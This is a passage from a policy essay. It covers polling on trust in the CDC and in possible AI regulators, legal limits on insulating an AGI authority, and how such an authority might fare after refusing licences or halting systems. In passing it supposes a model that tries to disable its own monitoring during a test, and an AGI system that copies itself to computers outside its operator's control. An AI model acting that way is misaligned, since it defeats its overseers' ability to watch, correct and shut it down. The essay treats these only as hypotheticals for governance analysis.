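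This is only suggestive. The pollsters asked just 175 independents about the schedule, and many of them also thought the government had cut health programmes too much. The Axios/Ipsos poll, which began later, found that trust fell by only seven points among independents. A proper test would compare reactions to the same schedule when the old committee had recommended it and when a politician had imposed it. But the policy's effect on trust also matters to a government deciding whether to take over an agency, because control lets politicians change the policy.

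An agency can lose a lot of trust without this kind of takeover, as the CDC did during the pandemic. Adkins reports that the share of Republicans rating the CDC good or excellent fell 54 points, from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, compared with a 45-point drop among Democrats between 2024 and 2026. The agency had become associated with lockdowns, masks and vaccine mandates that many Republicans opposed, though nobody had dismissed the vaccine advisers. Democrats may have reacted similarly to Kennedy's policies.

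That earlier collapse also makes the small Republican gains more telling, because Republicans had plenty of room to rise. In Gallup's poll they started at 19% and reached only 32% after almost two years of an administration they mostly supported. KFF (2026) found in July that about six in ten Republicans trusted Kennedy or Trump for reliable health information, while only about half of the public trusted the CDC, with little difference between the parties. Some Republicans apparently trust the politicians in charge more than the agency those politicians control, so a politician's popularity does not automatically transfer to a distrusted agency he takes over.

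A change of president alone had not caused such a collapse before. Gallup's overall rating for the CDC was 61% in 2009 and 66% in 2017, each the first year of a president from a different party than the last. But by 2025 the pandemic had made the agency a partisan issue, so its ratings may have depended more on who was president.

Americans also became more critical of other parts of the federal government. Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025) reports that Gallup's ratings of the tax, environmental and disaster relief agencies, among others, fell sharply from 2024 to 2025. AP's *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (2026) reports that majorities had little or no trust in federal information about elections, foreign affairs or the environment. Part of the CDC's loss probably comes from this wider distrust. But political control grew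 in other agencies too, so the wider distrust isn't a completely separate cause.

### Whether people noticed a loss of independence

If people trusted the CDC less because it had become less independent, their confidence in its independence should also have fallen, but the evidence that it did is surprisingly weak. WYDaily (2025), a local news site in Virginia, reported a KFF poll from spring 2025 in which 32% of Americans had at least some confidence that federal health agencies acted independently of outside interests. In January 2026 the figure was 34%, even though Kennedy had by then replaced the advisers and the government had bypassed their successors.

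The wording may explain this, because "outside interests" could easily make people think of drug companies, whose influence Kennedy had promised to reduce, rather than the president. Confidence was also so low at the start that it had little room to fall.

The Axios/Ipsos poll asked more directly whose views the childhood vaccine recommendations reflected. In March 2026, 30% said mainly the Trump administration's, another 30% said mainly those of career scientists, and 38% weren't sure. By then the administration had rewritten the schedule without the committee that normally advised on it. KFF found that only about half of Americans had heard much about the new schedule in January, which left many people with no reason to connect it with a loss of independence.

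Some people who did notice still trusted the CDC. In the Harvard poll, 54% of Republicans agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, yet 67% trusted the CDC's recommendations, so at least a fifth of Republicans held both views. They may have thought the old CDC was no better, or trusted the leaders whose beliefs were now shaping its advice. Democrats distrusted the CDC partly because of those same leaders. As with the Fed, people's reactions seem to depend partly on who gains control.

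### State health departments as a comparison

State health departments faced the same public as the CDC, with the same memories of the pandemic and growing distrust of government, but Kennedy did not run them. Harvard's pollsters asked about them in both years, so subtracting the change in trust in state departments from the change for the CDC should remove causes that affected both equally.

| Group | Change for the CDC (points) | Change for state departments (points) | Difference |
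|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | −27 | −14 | −13 |
| Democrats | −58 | −20 | −38 |
| Republicans | +4 | −9 | +13 |

On this measure, about half of the fall in trust in the CDC was specific to the agency, rising to about two-thirds among Democrats. The comparison also makes the Republican reaction look more favourable, because Republicans' trust in the CDC rose slightly while their trust in state health departments fell from 72% to 63%. Comparing the CDC with local health departments gives a similar result, as trust in them fell by 12 points overall.

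Events at the CDC probably affected trust in state health departments too, and subtraction works properly only if they didn't. When the Harvard pollsters asked in March 2025 how new federal leaders might affect state health departments, 53% of people expected their own department to work worse over the next four years. State departments had long relied on the CDC's advice, so distrust of the CDC could spread to them. If it did, federal political control also caused some of the 14-point fall in the states, and the table understates the damage.

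The error could also go the other way and make the CDC's loss of trust look too large. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) reports that states are increasingly separating their vaccine policies from federal advice. A Democrat whose state rejected the new schedule might trust the state health department more for standing up to Washington. That would hold up trust in the state departments with which the CDC is being compared.

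Comparing the CDC with state departments also can't separate the effect of political control from the effects of other changes at the CDC. State departments did not all adopt the new vaccine schedule, and they don't answer to the president, so the policy or the president's party could also explain the 13-point difference. A federal agency that kept its policies and leaders under Trump would be a better comparison for measuring the effect of party loyalty, if pollsters had asked the same trust question about one.

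In the Axios/Ipsos poll, 35% of people had more confidence in the vaccine guidelines of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a private association of children's doctors, while 8% had more confidence in the CDC's. People may prefer the academy partly because no politician appoints its leaders, but they also tend to trust doctors more than any government body. In 2026, 66% of Americans still trusted state health departments, which mostly answer to elected governors. Agencies can evidently keep fairly high trust under ordinary political oversight, so the CDC probably lost trust more because of how the government used its control than because it had control.

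## Polls on who should oversee powerful AI

The CDC had a lot of public trust to lose when politicians took control of it. A new public body with the power to license or halt the most capable AI systems would have no track record, so pollsters can only ask people what kind of body they would trust. Large majorities in Britain and the United States want oversight of AI, and many people prefer "independent" regulators or experts. But a body can be independent of AI companies or of politicians, and in most polls the pollsters don't specify which they mean.

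### Partnerships ahead of the government

For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, using the survey panel of RAND, the US research organisation where they work. They first asked how important it was for a responsible body, such as the US government or a non-profit, to monitor AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest rating and 78% gave at least 6.

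The survey then asked about increasingly capable AI systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could pick "none of the above" or one of six answers shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, or no oversight.

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

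Sargent and colleagues find it striking that the partnerships ranked above the US government, because the same people cared a lot about national competition. On ten-point scales, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading that high. Preferring partnerships may conflict less with these views than it seems to, since a public-private partnership can be entirely American and a multinational one can exclude China.

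People who were more worried about China did lean towards American control. Each extra point of concern raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, while each extra point of importance given to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's statistical estimates.)

The researchers treat "none of the above" as no opinion, but the question was about trust, so someone who distrusted every option would also have given that answer. The partnerships may therefore have been the least distrusted options rather than trusted ones.

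The question was also about who should *run* powerful AI, not who should regulate it. A respondent could want companies and the government to run it together and a separate regulator to oversee both. No option described insulation from politics, so "the US government" could mean the president or a commission whose members the president can't dismiss.

### Experts, companies and agencies

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) asked 2,036 Americans how much they trusted various groups to make sure AI has proper guardrails. People rated each group separately rather than choosing between them.

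| Group | Trust a lot or some |
|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 56% |
| Independent organisations | 54% |
| Non-profit organisations | 51% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% |
| State government agencies | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% |

Fathom's summary describes the 35% as trust in "the federal government", but the question was about elected officials. Federal agencies scored seven points higher. This fairly small gap is the survey's closest measure of whether people prefer a body at some distance from politicians, though people may not think of federal agencies as distant from them.

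Independent experts were only six points ahead of the technology companies. Respondents were told that these experts included people from groups representing the public interest. This flattering description probably made little difference, because "independent organisations", without any such description, scored almost as well. Fathom commissioned the poll and promotes independent organisations that would verify AI systems, so it had an interest in the result.

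Only 43% of people in Fathom's survey were confident that government and technology companies could work together on guardrails, even though public-private partnerships were popular in the RAND survey. People may choose a partnership as the best of several poor options without expecting it to work well.

Another poll asked about AI that far exceeds human abilities. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described "superhuman AI" to respondents and asked who should decide whether and how to develop it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that international scientific organisations came first and national regulatory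 agencies a very close second, followed by independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. However, people who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first.

A poll by the survey company Verasight, *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), seems to contradict these results. Verasight asked 2,840 registered voters who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, and 43% chose the companies developing it, 28% the government, and 26% an independent third-party body.

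But "responsible" can mean having a duty as well as having authority. Most people would hold a carmaker responsible for making safe cars and still want someone else to inspect them. Verasight's next survey, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), supports this reading. It found that 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, while 15% wanted the company to have it. It also found that 89% agreed that independent third parties should have to review the most powerful models, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block a risky one. Many people apparently want companies to make AI safe, outsiders to check it and the government to stop it if necessary.

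### Britain's preference for an independent regulator

The highest support for an independent regulator comes from Britain. In a poll the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2025, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. The institute, a think tank that studies data and AI, wants binding rules for AI. Parker (2025) used its research in *Great (public) expectations* to argue that AI should be "safe before sale".

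Support is lower when people have to choose between several bodies. When a survey published by the Alan Turing Institute (2023) asked who should make sure that people use AI safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. By 2024/25 the figure was 58%, according to the research organisation NatCen. The later survey covered 3,513 people as part of a publicly funded research programme (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). The difference between 58% and 89% probably reflects the question more than any change of mind, since it is easy to support an independent regulator when the question offers no alternative.

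### Independent of whom?

Someone could support an "independent regulator" only because they want it to be independent of AI companies, without wanting to insulate it from politicians. A regulator under a minister's direct control could be fully independent of those companies.

The British polls mostly seem to compare outside regulation with self-regulation by companies. For the 89% result, Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, describes the alternative as letting private companies regulate themselves. The 2024/25 survey put government and independent regulators in the same answer. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that over 75% wanted one or the other to oversee AI safety, rather than private companies alone.

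ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) suggests that many Britons would accept a regulator close to ministers. In the poll, 74% supported giving regulatory powers to the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the government's technology department. ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and respondents may have been endorsing regulation in general without knowing who ran the institute.

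Americans also have strong reasons to think of companies when they hear "independent". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that distrust of large technology companies crosses party lines.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. This poll is the best evidence that Americans want AI regulators to be independent of politicians as well as companies. But like Feinstein's experiment on American agencies, it combined independence with expertise, so respondents may have been responding to the expertise.

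In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of US voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Bipartisan control keeps either party from dominating an agency but leaves politicians involved. Perhaps many people mainly want to keep the other party from controlling AI, and would accept either a bipartisan agency or one insulated from politics.

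### Confidence in the government depends on who runs it

In 2024, when Biden was president, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The figures for each party include people who lean towards it.

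| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

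The overall figure for the government rose by only five points because a nine-point fall among Republicans partly offset a 20-point rise among Democrats. Democrats also lost some confidence in companies, but much less, so most of their shift was specific to the government. Republicans' confidence in both rose by similar amounts, perhaps because they had become more relaxed about AI or saw the companies as allies of the administration.

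As with the CDC, confidence rose less among members of the president's party than it fell among members of the other party. Even with their own party in power, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government on AI.

In Fathom's survey, trust in independent experts differed less by party than trust in federal agencies did. Among Democrats, 59% trusted independent experts and 40% trusted federal agencies, compared with 56% and 50% among Republicans. But people were rating experts who had not yet regulated anything. Republicans and Democrats still disagree about the Fed, which has had legal protection for decades.

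Americans' low confidence in the government on AI predates Trump's second term. GovAI (2019), a research group on AI policy, found that Americans trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage AI. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. People in countries with more trust in the government to regulate AI may not share Americans' enthusiasm for outside experts.

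### How much attention AI gets

AI had become a prominent issue by autumn 2026, but not the most pressing one for most Americans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Navigator Research found that people increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy.

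These answers measure worry better than attention. People can think AI is moving too fast without following any argument about who should regulate it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already held that view in February, well before the autumn. Surveys that ask about attention directly also find that most people have heard of the issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 78% said in February and March that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

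The parties may be moving apart as AI gets more attention. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump, and AI regulation divided Republicans and Democrats least. In a poll for *The Economist* around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC put the figures at 76% and 54%. These polls came from different pollsters, so the gap may not have widened. But Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down, and Republicans may have followed him, as many seem to have done on interest rates. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

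In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Most voters also think the Trump administration and Congress don't take AI's risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). These views could lead people to favor a body outside politics, or to want politicians who take AI more seriously.

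### Judging a body that does not exist

Few of these questions mentioned a drawback. Quinnipiac's did, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Gallup also named a trade-off in 2025, and only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules on safety and data security. Support for regulation therefore seems to hold up when people are warned in general terms about slower progress. But slower progress is a vague drawback that affects nobody in particular, unlike a lost job or a delayed medical treatment. None of the questions mentioned the specific drawback of insulation, which is that voters could not easily overrule the body if they disliked its decisions.

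People can also support the same hypothetical regulator for incompatible reasons. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them only to slow down. Both groups could support an independent regulator, but the first group would be disappointed if it approved a new model under strict conditions, and the second group would be disappointed if it banned all new models for two years. Support in advance can't show how much people would trust the regulator after either decision, or whether the disappointed group would accept it.

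A vignette experiment could deal with part of this problem by telling only some people that the president could dismiss the AI body's head. None of these polls did so. The only question with randomized wording was about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight told some people that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and support was 64% in that group and 69% among the rest. Among Republicans, support was 48% with his name and 59% without it. A politician's name can evidently put off some of that politician's opponents, even on an issue where the parties often agree. But Sanders was named as the person who proposed the fund, not as someone who would control it, so the result can't show how people would react to political control of an AI regulator.

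## Which pattern an AGI authority would follow

Bernie Sanders has proposed a federal agency with power over the most advanced AI. His is one of several proposals for an AGI authority, which differ in what the authority would decide and how much they would insulate it from politicians. Both differences affect which existing agency it would come to resemble.

### Three designs

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor the most capable systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of any it found. Cappelletti reports that companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds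 people across a broad range of tasks, so the agency could license only systems short of AGI. A board of experts would advise the agency. However, Sanders and Casar mention no fixed terms or limits on dismissal, and a president can normally dismiss a cabinet member at will.

A bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory AI testing inside the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). ControlAI wants a regulator with more distance from politicians. It would move the government's AI testing institute out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent regulator, with staggered terms and a balance between the parties.

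The proposal that most closely copies a central bank is Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, but it is a draft by one person, Fred Lumiere, so it carries little political weight. Under it, a seven-member commission would oversee AI safety. The Senate would confirm members for staggered 14-year terms, the president could remove them only for cause, and the commission would fund itself. The Fed has nearly the same protections.

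Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the methods of bank supervisors. Supervisors make banks hold more capital when they take more risk, and Mehta would require more safeguards for riskier AI systems that companies use internally. The risk score multiplies a model's computing power by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing power, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40, and cutting its reach to 0.1 would lower the score to 8. If scores rose quickly across the leading companies, officials would have to respond publicly, but they would still decide how far to tighten the rules. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary scheme run by two offices of the Commerce Department, so it would lack a central bank's insulation from politics.

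Other proposals would have a public body build or run the most advanced AI itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train the largest models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop such models and distribute access to them. One way to share access, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to let customers in all participating countries use the model over the internet.

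A joint project would get much of its insulation from having several governments in charge, since no single one could easily give it orders. But an international body can also be under close political control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which a technical body would maintain limits on AI. A political council, with only the United States and China as members at first, could veto the technical body's recommendations and would set its budget.

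### What American law allows

American law now rules out the most important protection in the central bank design. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, at will. A 1914 statute had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority held that making binding rules, investigating companies and suing them are executive powers. It reasoned that officials who use such powers must answer to the president so that the president can answer for them to the people.

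An authority that licensed AI models or ordered companies to shut them down would almost certainly use executive power too, so Congress could not protect the authority's heads from dismissal. Staggered terms and seats for both parties would then offer little protection. The FTC is meant to have five members from both parties, but the dismissals left it with two, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review.

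On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld dismissal protection for Fed governors, reasoning that the country's first national banks had also been free of presidential control. Trump had tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud. The Court let her stay in office while her case continued because he had not given her a proper chance to respond.

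AI regulation has no such history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far and suggests that any others may need a founding-era precedent. Congress can't simply give the job to the Fed either, because the Court barred it from giving the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", according to the law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS*. Even the Fed's protection may be weak in practice. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) notes that the Court did not define "cause" precisely, which might let a president dismiss governors on a pretext.

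The history in *Cook* also illustrates how insulation can affect credibility and public support differently. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the first national bank because he thought the mere suspicion of political manipulation would destroy its credit. Forty years later, Andrew Jackson attacked its successor as a tool of the rich, vetoed the renewal of its charter and won re-election easily. Independence may have reassured the bank's creditors while making it easy for a popular president to attack. But nobody polled voters in 1832, and they had other reasons to choose Jackson.

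Congress could still give an AGI authority its own budget and require it to publish its evidence. A body that only tested models and reported the results might also keep dismissal protection, because *Slaughter* leaves room for agencies that use no executive power, but the power to refuse licences would then have to sit with someone else.

Another option is to make the regulator partly private. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would be modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) explains that the brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar body for AI. This would distance the regulator somewhat from politicians,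 but people who want a regulator independent of AI companies may not trust one that those companies fund.

Without an insulated body, politicians may control AGI directly rather than leave it uncontrolled. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of advanced models, on criteria it has not specified. Bodies inside government can also change quickly. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) notes that the government dismantled and repurposed the US AI Safety Institute within two years of creating it.

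### How it compares with older bodies

The table compares an AGI authority with four kinds of body whose records might help predict public trust in it. The entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Central bank in calm years | ECB in the euro crisis | Courts | Food or drug regulator | AGI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Yes, an inflation target | Yes, but people judged it on jobs too | No | Partly, through tests of safety | Partly for licences, hardly at all for running AGI |
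| Visible results | Prices, every week | Unemployment, rescue terms | A few famous rulings | Mainly scandals and new products | Costs and accidents, but not disasters it prevents |
| Distributive choices | Real, but few people notice | Large and obvious | In some cases | Some, such as how long patients wait | Small for most licences, very large for rationing |
| Salience | Low | High | Low until a dispute | Low until a scare | High from the start |
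| Party division | Modest | Mostly between countries | Varies, large in the US | Often modest, but can grow in a crisis | Modest so far, perhaps growing |
| Who would take over | Finance minister or president | National governments | Governing party | Health or farm minister | President, or the strongest governments in a joint project |

A licensing body looks most like a food or drug regulator, because both decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. But AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that a similar agency for AI could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture it. A drug regulator can learn from its mistakes because it makes many decisions on fairly similar products, while an AGI authority might make only a few major decisions a year, each on a system unlike the last.

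A body that ran AGI would have more in common with the ECB, because both control something a whole economy relies on. But the ECB had a decade of fairly quiet work before its crisis, while an AGI authority would start under close public attention.

Party division is the hardest entry to predict. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes several AI bills with sponsors from both parties, including one that would require a human-activated "kill switch". But Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and the Republican speaker of the House warned against smothering innovation. Members of Congress may find it easier to agree that someone should regulate AI than to agree on a particular decision.

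### Why prevented disasters earn little trust

Low inflation is also the absence of something bad, but people can see it. They buy food every week, statisticians publish a figure every month, and many people remember prices rising faster. If inflation matches the central bank's 2% target, people can see that the bank has done its job.

The same kind of reasoning supports far less confidence in an authority that prevents a rare disaster. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 2% a year if the authority is useless and 1% a year if it works well. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 81.7% if it is useless and 90.4% if it works. Someone who started out 50% confident that the authority works should, after ten years without a disaster, be only about 53% confident, or 90.4 ÷ (90.4 + 81.7).

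The person would learn much more from a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 18.3% if the authority is useless and 9.6% if it works, so after a disaster the person's confidence should fall to about 34%. A reasonable public would therefore gain a little trust in the authority after each decade without a disaster and lose a lot after one failure. People who overreact to bad news would lose even more.

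Drug regulators have sometimes been able to point to the harm a drug did in countries that allowed it. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly withheld approval of the sedative thalidomide. Countries that had allowed it then found that it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Americans could see what Kelsey had spared them by looking at Britain and West Germany. An AGI authority might have a similar success if it refused a model and another country released a similar one that caused serious but limited damage. A disaster that affected every country would allow no such comparison.

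The authority could instead publish near misses, such as a model that tried to disable its own monitoring during a test. But companies would want to keep many details secret, and some test results could help criminals. Under the framework in ARI (2026), the government would receive confidential filings from companies and publish a combined report once a year. That would protect sensitive information but make it harder for the public to judge whether the authority had prevented anything.

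### Refusing a licence

Suppose a company applies to release a new model. In the authority's tests, the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 3 of 50 attempts, and the published limit is zero. The authority withholds the licence until the company fixes the fault, which takes four months.

When an AGI authority refuses to approve a new model, hardly anyone loses something they already had. The company and its investors lose money, but its customers keep using the old model. Some people would have benefited from the new one, but they probably don't know it. Since the harm and the benefit of the refusal are both hard to see, public opinion will depend mostly on what people hear about the test.

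The glyphosate experiment is the most relevant here because it also concerned a technical judgement about safety. Together with Feinstein's, it suggests that the authority would gain more trust by explaining its tests well than by telling people that the president can't dismiss its head. The experiment on stakeholders in food safety suggests that the company will be harder to convince.

If the company then says that the instructions are in any textbook and asks the president for help, the dispute becomes political. The experiment on aged meat suggests that the authority may lose legitimacy when politicians publicly press it, whether or not it gives in. If it resists, many of the president's supporters may turn against it, as Republicans seem to have done with Jerome Powell, even if average trust holds steady because the president's opponents trust it more.

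Public trust in the politicians who created the authority would probably change little as long as they stayed out of the dispute. As in the Zurich game and its online version, delegating would reduce both the blame and the credit they received. A president who personally blocked a dangerous model might therefore earn more credit than one who left the decision to experts, but would also take more of the blame if the delay proved pointless.

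Some proposals would avoid refusals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a framework from OpenAI that would require an evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. Nobody could fairly accuse the evaluator of holding back a useful product. If the model later caused harm, the evaluator's warning should protect its reputation, though perhaps not fully, since Hill's participants shifted some blame even to an agency that had no power to change the result.

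Granting a licence may be riskier for public trust than refusing one. Suppose the authority correctly finds that a model is safe, and companies use it to replace 200,000 accountants. The accountants may well blame the authority, even though its task was to prevent disasters rather than protect jobs, much as Europeans judged the ECB by unemployment.

### Halting a system or rationing access

Suppose an AGI system is already reading medical scans for hundreds of hospitals and managing deliveries for thousands of firms. Inspectors discover that it has been copying itself to computers outside its operator's control. The authority orders the operator to shut it down.

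A shutdown causes visible harm within days. Scans pile up because hospitals no longer employ enough radiologists to read them, and firms send workers home. A cancer patient whose diagnosis comes a month late can describe the harm on television, but anyone the shutdown saved can't, because nobody can know who they are or whether the system would have hurt anyone.

ARI's framework allows the government to issue emergency orders, subject to prompt review by judges. If people care about fair procedure, such a review should make an AGI authority's orders easier to accept. It will help less if the evidence is secret, because the public would have to trust the judges as well as the authority.

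After three weeks, engineers find a safe way to run the system at a fifth of its former capacity. The authority must choose among hospitals, the army, power companies and the firms that will pay the most. If it serves several countries, it must also decide how much capacity each one gets. The tests used to find the safe capacity can't determine whether a cancer clinic in Ohio should come before a flood warning service in Bangladesh. The ECB faced a similar choice over emergency credit for Greek banks in 2015.

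The ECB's record is the best evidence for this case. Roth and colleagues estimate that net trust falls by 2.9 to 5.5 points for each percentage point rise in unemployment. At that rate, a shutdown that raised unemployment by two points would lower net trust by about 6 to 11 points. This is only a rough guide, because the smaller estimate is compatible with no effect. The fall could also be much larger, because the authority would have caused the job losses directly.

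Trust in politicians could move either way. At first they might escape blame, because an expert body gave the order. But in the United States the president could immediately dismiss the authority's head and appoint someone who would restart the system. Once people realised this, leaving the order in place would look like the president's own choice. In a country with real dismissal protection, ministers could more honestly say that they were unable to reverse the order, though voters might ask who had put them in that position. Voters could remove those ministers at the next election, but not the authority's leaders. A party that had promised to keep control of AI at home might suffer most, like the Eurosceptic parties in the German experiment on bank failures.

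Choosing whom to spare could damage public trust more than the shutdown itself. If the authority restored access first to a company that had donated to the governing party, many people would assume, as in the Danish pay experiment, that the government had arranged it, even if the company ran a hospital network and had an excellent case for going first.

### Who should make distributive choices

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that insulated agencies should not make choices like these. He would let a legislature insulate an agency only if the legislature can set a clear goal and check whether the agency meets it, the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and politicians have trouble keeping their promises about it. The agency also must not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses or about society's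 values, because voters should be able to remove the people who make those choices.

Licensing comes close to meeting these conditions. Legislators could state which dangerous abilities a model must not have, and large majorities support safety standards for AI. Politicians would also find it hard to keep a promise of strict tests, because they would be tempted to approve a popular model before an election or when China seemed to be catching up. A short emergency halt can also meet most of the conditions if the law defines the danger clearly. Rationing access to AGI does not meet the last condition.

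Defenders of insulation can reply that political control would make trust partisan, as seems to have happened at the CDC. A president who decided which hospitals got AGI first could provoke the same reaction, with much more at stake.

This reply shows that political control can do harm, but not that insulation would prevent a partisan split. Life terms have not prevented one over the Supreme Court. Insulation can also protect officials who make serious mistakes. Katz and Miran (2024) complain that Fed officials face pressure to resign over their personal trading but not over "ruinous policy errors". They want more presidential oversight of the Fed's board, which they think would make the board more democratically legitimate. The CDC's recent experience gives little reason to expect that such oversight would also raise trust.

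Tucker's argument would allow a legislature to vote in advance on an order of priority, for example emergency services first, then hospitals, then everyone else, without a president controlling each decision. The authority would apply that order and decide how much capacity was safe. Tucker also wants the law to specify beforehand what happens when an emergency takes an agency to the limits of its powers. The law could let the authority halt a system for 30 days and require a vote to extend the halt.

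Elected politicians would then share responsibility for the most painful choices, and some of the anger would fall on people voters can remove. But they might vote to restart an unsafe system, because their constituents could see the harm the halt was doing but not the disaster it was preventing. Requiring a vote to end the halt early, rather than to extend it, would reduce that risk but give the authority more power. Either rule is probably better for trust than having the authority choose between patients on its own.

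### A conditional forecast

If an AGI authority mainly tests and licenses models, and there is no disaster or fight with the head of government, trust in it will probably resemble trust in a food regulator. Many people will know little about it, and its legal protection from political interference will raise trust only slightly. Companies and campaigners will argue about its tests without changing many people's minds.

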